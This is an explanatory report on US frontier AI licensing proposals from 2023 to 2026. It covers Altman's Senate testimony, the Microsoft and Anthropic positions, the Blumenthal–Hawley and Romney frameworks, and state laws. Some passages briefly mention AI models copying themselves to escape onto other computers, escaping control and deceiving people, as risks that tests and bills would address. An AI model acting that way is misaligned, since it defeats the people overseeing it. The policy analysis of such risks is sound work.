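# Why Frontier AI Licensing Stalled in the United States after 2023

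## What is an AI license, and how does it differ from lighter rules?

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require companies to get the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for such a system, and senators of both parties took up the idea, but Congress never enacted it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed lighter rules, and as of early December 2026 no American statute requires a license for a frontier model.

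An AI license is permission that a developer must obtain from the government before training or releasing a covered model. Without it, the training or release is unlawful. This follows *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which describes licensing regimes as those that authorize an activity that is "otherwise legally prohibited." Some people use the word more loosely, so there is dispute over whether the United States already has licensing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Within months, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argued that the government was licensing models anyway.

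### Four questions

Four questions separate a license from its neighbors:

1. Does the law forbid the activity until the government gives permission?
2. Who must prove what?
3. Who sets the safety standard?
4. Can the government withdraw permission?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and opposes AI licensing, calls a license "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The exclusion matters most when officials do nothing. If an agency is short of staff or can't decide, a model that needs a license can't be released, while under any lighter rule it can. A deadline can weaken this difference, because a license granted automatically when the deadline passes works much like a power to object. The federal drug law of 1938, for example, gave regulators only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe*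 (2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier models.

Lawmakers also have to choose which activity to forbid without a license. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) lists three options: training a model, releasing its weights (the trained parameters), and opening access to it over the internet. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), argue that requiring a license only at release may be too late. Thieves can steal a model before launch, and companies use new models internally and give them to outside testers well before releasing them to the public.

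Under a license, the developer has to show that its model meets the standard, while in a lawsuit the injured person generally has to show that the developer fell short. This difference matters because there is often little evidence about a new AI model, and the side with the burden of proof loses when there isn't enough.

A developer can write its own standard, or a legislature, an agency or a court can supply one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

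Altman's 2023 proposal included an agency that "could take that license away." The power to revoke a license gives officials leverage over a company after it releases a model, when new dangers tend to surface. That leverage is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because revoking the developer's license does not delete the copies.

### Six kinds of rule

Registration requires developers to tell the government about themselves or their models, but not to get permission. A transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they can release models without approval. Under a mandatory audit, an outside examiner checks whether the developer follows the rules. A duty of care legally requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A blocking power lets the government stop an otherwise lawful model,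 but the developer may proceed unless officials act.

| Rule | Forbidden until permitted? | Who must prove what? | Who sets the safety standard? | Can officials withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No, filing is enough | Developer identifies itself | No one | There is none to withdraw |
| Transparency law | No | Developer discloses its plans and test results | Mostly the developer | There is none to withdraw |
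| Mandatory audit | No | Auditor reports whether the developer complied | Whoever wrote the rules under audit | There is none to withdraw |
| Duty of care | No | Plaintiff shows a lack of reasonable care | Courts, usually after harm | There is none to withdraw |
| Blocking power | No | Officials show that the legal test for blocking is met | Legislature or agency | No permission exists, but officials can stop the model |
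| License | Yes | Developer shows that the model meets the standard | Legislature or agency | Yes |

Statutes do not always use these terms this way. Guha and colleagues describe ordinary registration as close to a box-ticking exercise, but they note that the Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits. That kind of registration is effectively a license. A single law can also combine several tools, as each of the three state laws on frontier models does.

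### A model that is ready for release tomorrow

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to release it tomorrow. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of a model's scale. California, New York and Illinois all use a compute threshold, a cut-off for coverage, of 10^26, so this model is at three times the line. Suppose too that the developer had revenue above $500 million last year, which brings it under the heavier duties for large developers, and that every law mentioned here is already in force. (New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois audit rule a year later.)

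**Registration.** New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a license, but the section has no approval step. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, plus whatever else the state office prescribes. A developer that has filed and paid its share of the office's costs can release a model immediately. One that has not filed faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule.

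California's SB 53, a transparency law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments and their results, "before, or concurrently with" release. The statute does not block a release if the results are bad, but the developer's own framework might, and the law requires the developer to follow it. However, the developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under the text of the law, it could therefore loosen a rule and release a model the next day. Developers must report serious incidents to officials within 15 days of discovery, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

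**Mandatory audit.** In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explains. The annual audit covers the company's compliance with the act, so no auditor has to examine each model before its release. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. Since the act largely requires developers to write a safety framework and keep to it, a developer can pass the audit by following a weak framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. After Altman's testimony in 2023, an article in The Conversation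 proposed licensing the auditors instead of the AI companies.

**Duty of care.** The developer files nothing and decides for itself whether to release a model. It must take the precautions a reasonable company would take against foreseeable harms, and it would be wise to keep records of its tests. If someone is hurt, a court decides, perhaps years later, whether the developer's judgment was good enough. *Certified Safe* notes that AI firms already face some liability for negligence. A statute could spell out the duty or let an attorney general enforce it.

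Under a **blocking power**, a developer may release a model unless officials stop it. The law may require the developer to give notice or hand over test results first, but if the government does not respond, the release goes ahead. The events of June 2026 suggest how such a power works in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing because a company that has watched officials remove a rival's product will wait for approval before releasing its own. That may well describe how companies now behave, but no statute made their releases unlawful without permission. On the definition used here, the government was blocking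 models and applying pressure without a licensing law.

Under a licensing law, a developer needs permission before it can release a model. If the law covers only release, the developer can lawfully train the model but must wait for a decision before releasing it. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme that begins before training, when the developer applies for authorization to train. The application gives details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will grow, and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator sets requirements for lawful release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. After training, the model undergoes these experiments, and if it passes, a document sets the conditions of its use. A company that trains without authorization breaks the law even before release, and one that follows every step may still be barred from releasing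 its model as planned if the regulator finds an experiment unconvincing.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Proponents of licensing point to three industries that already work this way. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each type of airliner only after the manufacturer shows that the design meets the agency's requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until its maker presents evidence from clinical trials that it is safe and effective. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of commercial reactors and lets the public comment or take part in hearings.

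It is less clear how well the comparison applies to AI. Crash tests work because they imitate real car accidents. Guha and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model has no single task for a test to imitate, so a regulator would have to write a safety standard without knowing what people will use the product for. Any rule with a real safety standard faces this problem, but it is most serious for licensing, because the agency needs its criteria before the first product can be sold.

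Developers also update their models often, and someone has to decide when a changed model needs a new license. The FDA has begun to approve some future changes to AI medical devices in advance, which suggests one solution. Licensing could also be too slow. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, long enough for several generations of AI models to come out, though reviews have since become much faster.

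### What a licensing bill needs in Congress

A president can use some older powers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* argues that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation." The House of Representatives and the Senate would both have to pass the same bill in identical words. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not passed by the end has to start again.

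Most bills go first to a committee, a group of members responsible for a subject such as commerce or the judiciary. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, and most bills never reach a vote.

A simple majority of the Senate's 100 members is enough to pass a bill, but ending debate so that the vote can take place usually requires 60 votes. A party with fewer than 60 seats therefore needs votes from the other party to pass almost any new regulatory law. The Senate can skip these steps for uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting.

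The president can then sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member voted, a licensing law the president opposed would need 67 senators and 290 representatives.

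## Who asked for AI licensing in 2023, and what did they propose?

The push for licensing began in earnest on May 16, 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony about AI from Sam Altman of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. By early September, Microsoft had published a licensing plan, 24 researchers had described how licenses for frontier models could work, and two pairs of senators had drawn up proposals. These plans all used the word "license" but differed in what they would have licensed.

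### The hearing of May 16

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing by playing a fake recording of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had an obligation to do better with AI. Senators of both parties repeated this regret throughout the morning. Much of it concerned Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them."

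Altman set out his plan when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to propose two or three rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license every AI project whose capabilities passed a set level, with the power to revoke a license later. He also wanted safety standards focused on dangerous capabilities, with specific tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he wanted experts independent of both the company and the agency to audit whether a model met the standards.

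This was a proposal for a license in the full sense, but as Altman described it, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have needed one. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today." He meant it for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and he did not know how long that would take.

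Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the line for licensing should be. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though officials would have to move it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to change a person's beliefs or behavior. The second example is hard to reconcile with what he had told Hirono. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. Read literally, Altman's persuasion test might have covered models that were already on sale.

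Altman's written statement, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, was looser still. It suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, while in his spoken testimony he referred to "licensing and testing requirements." These are very different requests, because Congress could have passed a registration law with no approval step and still adopted one of the options OpenAI had suggested.

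Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders published *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for an international authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects. They wanted companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold to be exempt from licenses and audits. OpenAI therefore argued fairly consistently in 2023 that strict rules should apply only to a few very advanced systems.

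Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organization because he thought the risks were too numerous and the technology was moving too fast for existing agencies to handle separately. He told Kennedy that AI needed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before widespread release. A developer would have to make a safety case arguing that its product's benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. A "nimble monitoring agency" would then follow the product and could recall it.

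Marcus and Altman made similar proposals with different thresholds. Marcus worried about products that reach 100 million people without outside review, and he was willing to let companies release them to one million or ten million people first so that problems would be found sooner. This approach makes sense for misinformation or bad medical advice, where the harm grows with the audience. It works less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single user might be enough. Altman's threshold would cover such a model regardless of how few people used it.

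Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM wanted "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She pointed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a similar approach. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked her whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, she answered, "I don't think so." Asked whether companies should need a license to produce AI tools, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes."

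Montgomery argued that regulators already had authority over many of the harms under discussion, and that waiting for a new agency would delay action on them. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono raised a harder problem for IBM's approach. She said it is difficult to sort tools by use because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery had softened a little by the end. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely," but then asked only that Congress have the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

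### Which senators wanted an agency?

The law firm Pillsbury named Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and he wanted an agency that could issue and revoke AI licenses. Welch had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency." He planned to reintroduce a bill with Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, to create a digital technology commission. Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars. Durbin hoped the United States would create an agency but doubted that the government could respond quickly or expertly enough.

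Thirteen senators attended. Of the four, only Graham was a Republican. None of the four sat on the subcommittee holding the hearing; they came from the full Judiciary Committee. The subcommittee's two leaders, who would write the best-known licensing proposal that September, both had misgivings.

Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate." He suggested a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how existing law applied to many of the harms. Hawley thought the threat of a very large lawsuit would change companies' behavior anyway. Blumenthal worried about resources. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will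 run circles around them." He estimated that government regulation had five failures for every success.

Most of the other senators had different priorities. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters' rights and privacy; Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about false election information and local news; and Alex Padilla of California asked about languages other than English. Kennedy called Marcus's idea of a safety review "a good one" but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it. The senators widely agreed that AI needed rules and that Congress had waited too long with social media, but this agreement did not extend to requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

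Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some oversight but cautioned against rules they saw as too heavy-handed. When Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman said it could slow American companies until China or someone else overtook them, or burden small firms with rules that only a company like OpenAI could afford to follow. He thought the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, the danger of being "slowed down" was a main part of his message, Fortune (2025) reported.

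### Microsoft, Google and Anthropic

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published the most detailed company plan on May 25, 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The plan divided AI into applications, models, and the data centers that run them. Existing laws and regulators would deal with most applications. A new agency would license the most capable models. Developers would have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and have inside and outside experts test a model before release.

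Microsoft also wanted licenses for the operators of data centers used to train and run these models. Operators would have had to meet security standards and know who their customers were. This would have given a regulator another way to enforce the rules, since a very large data center is much harder to hide than software. Microsoft itself would have needed both licenses, as a developer and as an operator, though it could bear the cost more easily than most companies.

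Google opposed a central AI regulator. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, it supported a "hub-and-spoke" system rather than a "Department of AI." A body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, would advise the regulators of each industry. Bank regulators would oversee AI in banking, for example, and health regulators in medicine. Google's position was close to IBM's and had the same gap, because if every regulator looks only at uses in its own industry, no one is responsible for examining a general-purpose model before its release.

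Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on July 25, 2023. He recommended securing the supply chain for AI, including chips and trained models; creating a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models; and funding research into how to measure what AI systems can do. His recommendations did not include licensing, but he wanted new models to pass rigorous safety tests before companies could release them to the public, with outside parties and government national security experts doing some of the testing.

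Amodei asked for mandatory testing before release, but his recommendations did not say who would decide whether a model had passed. The requirement would amount to licensing if a developer had to wait for a government body to accept the results, but not if a private tester could certify the model or the developer could judge the results itself. It would be a stretch to count Anthropic with OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that asked for licenses in 2023, though the rule Amodei described was stricter than anything Google or IBM supported.

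### The researchers' version

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was the fullest treatment of licensing that summer. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Britain. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. No author listed Anthropic or Meta.

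According to a note on the paper's first page, authorship did not imply that a person endorsed every claim or that their employer endorsed the paper. The paper therefore cannot be read as the industry's own request for licensing, despite its authors' affiliations. For example, it discussed licenses and had two Google researchers among its authors, although Google had argued against a central regulator a month earlier.

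"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three "building blocks": a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and some way to make developers comply. It listed licensing as one option for the third, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to fine companies, but did not recommend it outright. It described licensing as justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the risks.

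They described two kinds of license. A company would get and keep a deployment license by showing that it met a set of safety standards. A development license would apply earlier and might require the company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before a training run. They compared this with the special certificate that American law requires for testing experimental aircraft. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller developers with the cost.

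The paper acknowledged the risks of licensing more openly than most of its critics recognized. It warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licenses, that regulators who depended on industry for expertise might come to favor it, and that governments could abuse the power to stop a model. It also acknowledged that its definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law. It mentioned one simple option, which was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure that the state laws now use. It noted that a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models, because developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computing.

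Licensing also had some support outside the companies. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, wanted a licensing regime that would stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. In a January 2022 poll, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance, and an April survey found 70% support.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

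Despite their doubts in May, Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing first when they announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in September 2023. Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, which was a short five-part outline, not a bill.

Companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)," or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would need a license from a new independent oversight body. To get one, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would track AI's effects on the economy, including jobs. State attorneys general might help with enforcement. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff partly addressed Hawley's complaint that regulators get captured.

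The heading called for a "licensing regime," but the first sentence under it required companies only "to register" with the body. The next sentence set licensing conditions, so the senators probably did mean a license. Those conditions covered a company's procedures. A developer needed a testing program, but the outline didn't specify what would happen if the tests went badly. It also gave no grounds for refusing or revoking a license and set no compute threshold.

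The senators named GPT-4, then the best-known model on the market, as one that licensing should cover. In May, Altman had told the same subcommittee that licensing was not meant for existing models, and in July Anderljung and colleagues had warned against licensing them.

**Legal accountability.** People could sue AI companies whose products violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other recognized harms, as Hawley had suggested at the May hearing. The oversight body could also take action against the companies. Congress would make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI, and would directly ban some harms, including election interference and sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The law firm Crowell warned that the right to sue could produce a spate of lawsuits.

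**National security.** Congress would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries responsible for serious human rights abuses.

**Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or otherwise disclose them, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents.

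**Consumers and children.** The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as given in AGORA, would require companies using AI in high-risk situations to install "safety brakes." Microsoft's blueprint had used the term for a way to shut off or override an AI that controls something like a power grid. The senators used it for notice that AI was making a decision and a right to have a person review that decision. They also wanted to give people control over how AI systems use their personal data and to set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

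Only the first of the framework's five parts was about licensing, and the other four could have become law without it. A senator who distrusted agencies could still support the framework because it allowed lawsuits, which helped hold the coalition together. Support for the framework was therefore weak evidence of support for licenses.

Even supporters of the licensing provision thought it needed more detail. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the senators' approach but said a bill would have to add specific criteria. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, also noted that Congress would have to define the key elements before anyone could license AI developers.

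### The Warren–Graham bill

Graham had meanwhile joined Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in sponsoring a bill that included licensing, which was introduced on July 27 (U.S. Senate, 2023). The 158-page bill would have created a commission to regulate digital platforms, with an Office of Licensing inside it. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, called the bill the first outline of the kind of agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed in May.

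The bill would have required operators of "dominant platforms," identified by their monthly users and annual sales, to obtain a license. The Milken Institute listed Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube among the services that would need one. Each year, the operator's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would have had to certify that the platform was following the commission's rules. The office could have revoked the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had not tried to put right.

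These terms were far more exact than anything in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, but they addressed a different problem. In *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Senator Warren's office, 2023), the sponsors described a law about monopoly, privacy, bullying and the exploitation of children, and did not mention AI. Lenhart thought the bill's definition of a platform would probably include generative AI tools, because it covered services that answer users' queries with large amounts of information.

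A size test also works poorly as a safeguard against dangerous models. A new laboratory could release a very dangerous model without a license because the model would have no monthly users yet, while Facebook would need a license even if it stopped using AI. The size test did have one advantage, as Lenhart pointed out, because it would not hinder new companies the way a license based on risk might. She had not decided whether she favored licensing at all.

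### How deep did the agreement go?

The table compares the proposals that came closest to requiring permission. Google and IBM are absent because neither proposed a general license for AI models.

| Proposal | What would bring a developer under the rule? | What would need permission or a passed test? | Who would decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Capabilities, or compute as an easier substitute; no figure | Development and release | New agency |
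| Marcus | Release on a very large scale, around 100 million people | Wide release | New Cabinet-level agency, with outside scientists |
| Microsoft | A highly capable model; no figure | The model, and the data centers behind it | New agency |
| Amodei, Anthropic | A new and more powerful model; no figure | Public release | Left open |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Possible dangerous capabilities; 10^26 FLOP as one example | Wide release, and perhaps development | Left open |
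| Blumenthal–Hawley | A "sophisticated" general-purpose model such as GPT-4, or a high-risk use | Unclear | New independent body |
| Warren–Graham | Number of users and annual sales | Operating a dominant platform | Office in a new commission |

The largest disagreement was over whether any existing model should need a license. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have required OpenAI to get one for GPT-4, while Altman placed the requirement at some unknown point in the future. A company could support Altman's version with little immediate burden. If Congress had written a bill, this difference would have come up as soon as someone had to set the threshold.

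The proposals also differed on whether to license companies or models. The framework's conditions applied to a company's programs, much as a bank's license depends on how the bank is run, so a licensed company might release several models without seeking new approval. Altman and Marcus wanted a review of the model itself, which could delay each important release. *Frontier AI Regulation* noted that a government could license either companies or models, and left the choice open.

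None of the proposals defined how safe a model had to be to get a license. Altman gave examples of dangerous abilities and promised to send Kennedy's office more. Anderljung and colleagues went furthest, sorting models into four levels of risk. They thought a developer should not release a model at the top level, such as an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. But they had no agreed test for assigning models to levels, and they acknowledged that evaluation methods were at an early stage.

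The plans for licensing models also set no deadline for the agency's decision, no consequence for missing one, and no rule for when an updated model would need a new license. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a lighter risk assessment before each large update, and acknowledged in a footnote that "large" would have to be defined. These choices would determine whether a licensing law delayed a release by weeks or years, and how many companies it covered.

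Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, Inside Privacy (2023) reported, but the year ended without one. He and Hawley supplied some of the missing details in a different bill in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), that bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a federal evaluation program, and would fine them $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so.

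## Why did Congress not create an AI agency?

No licensing proposal from 2023 or 2024 reached a vote in Congress. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their framework into a licensing bill, and Senate leaders spent the fall of 2023 in private meetings on a wide range of AI issues. Other senators introduced a bill to review frontier models in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended.

### Schumer's forums and the Senate roadmap

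Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on September 12, 2023. Crowell reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework a "strong and positive" step. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that companies should not release models before they are safe, but said no country or company controls a "chokepoint" for AI. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought audits and certifications were "half-measures" on their own and wanted Congress to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Blumenthal said neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" in the text, and both asked for detailed suggestions.

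The next day Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, opened the first of nine "AI Insight Forums." He ran them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Senators moderated the forums behind closed doors. The first had 31 participants, including Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with union and civil rights leaders. More than 150 experts took part in the series.

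After the opening session, the forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security. Frontier model licensing was therefore a natural topic for only one or two of the nine forums.

In May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, the four senators published their conclusions in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Senate roadmap. It proposed neither an agency nor a license, and it did not report how many of the experts had wanted either. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards," which left the decision with the companies. They also asked committees to work out when mandatory testing before release would be justified. A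 license would also have needed a standard for passing the test.

The senators were much more definite about money, calling for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein observed in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024) that the roadmap did not "even contemplate a comprehensive AI law." The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, warned that leaving the details to committees could delay a law until it was too late to help. It asked Congress to license the most advanced general-purpose systems.

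### The House task force

House leaders set up their own bipartisan task force in February 2024, led by California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Its report, released on December 17, contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024).

Members of the House AI Task Force favored regulation by sector and wanted Congress to proceed in small steps, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). Their approach was close to what Google and IBM had asked for in 2023 and left the same gap for general-purpose models. It would have given a general AI agency little to do. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* described quick action as unlikely, and the Congress that had asked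 for the report ended 17 days after its release.

### The Romney group's license becomes a power to block

Senator Mitt Romney (R-UT) led the most developed attempt at licensing in these years, working with Senators Jack Reed (D-RI), Jerry Moran (R-KS) and Angus King (I-ME). In April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, they sent Schumer's group a letter with a two-page framework (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

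The framework would have covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would have had to notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft and get a license before releasing it. The license would have depended only on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Licenses would have come in tiers, so a developer could release a low-risk model with open weights but might be allowed to release a riskier one only to vetted customers.

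This was a true license, and it filled two gaps in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework by setting a threshold and naming the risks it covered. The senators offered four options for who would decide on licenses: a council of existing agencies, like the one that reviews foreign investment; the Commerce Department; the Energy Department; or a new agency. Romney called the plan a "starting point for discussion" (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, supported the plan in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but wanted it to cover systems that escape control even when their users mean well.

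On December 19 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill replaced the license with a power to block releases, and its findings gave no reason for the change. A developer would have had to run a government-designed test, send in the results and give notice of the planned release. A new office in the Commerce Department could then have reviewed the model and, within 90 days of accepting the notice, prohibited its release if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. If the office did nothing, the developer could release the model.

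The bill had gaps. It set no waiting period between notice and release, although it allowed the Commerce Secretary to set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, a developer could have sent its notice and released the model the same day, which would have made a later ban nearly useless for an open-weight model. The definition of a covered model also required that it be "accessible to users in the United States," which, read literally, excludes unreleased models. A committee could have fixed these problems, but AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* records no action after the bill's introduction. The bill died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired.

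### Hawley and Blumenthal try testing first

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would set up a compulsory testing program in the Energy Department and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. No one could release a covered model without complying.

The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, though its testing requirement resembles a license. The department would test a model and write a report, and a developer that had cooperated could release the model even if the results were alarming. The bill leaves unclear whether a developer may release a model while the department is still testing it. If the requirement to "participate" means finishing the tests, a slow department could delay a release much as a licensing agency could.

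The senators put off the question of licensing. Their bill would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including "licensing requirements." It would also require the secretary to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." The bill covers more kinds of harm than Romney's did, among them loss of control over an AI system, deception by the system and damage to labor markets.

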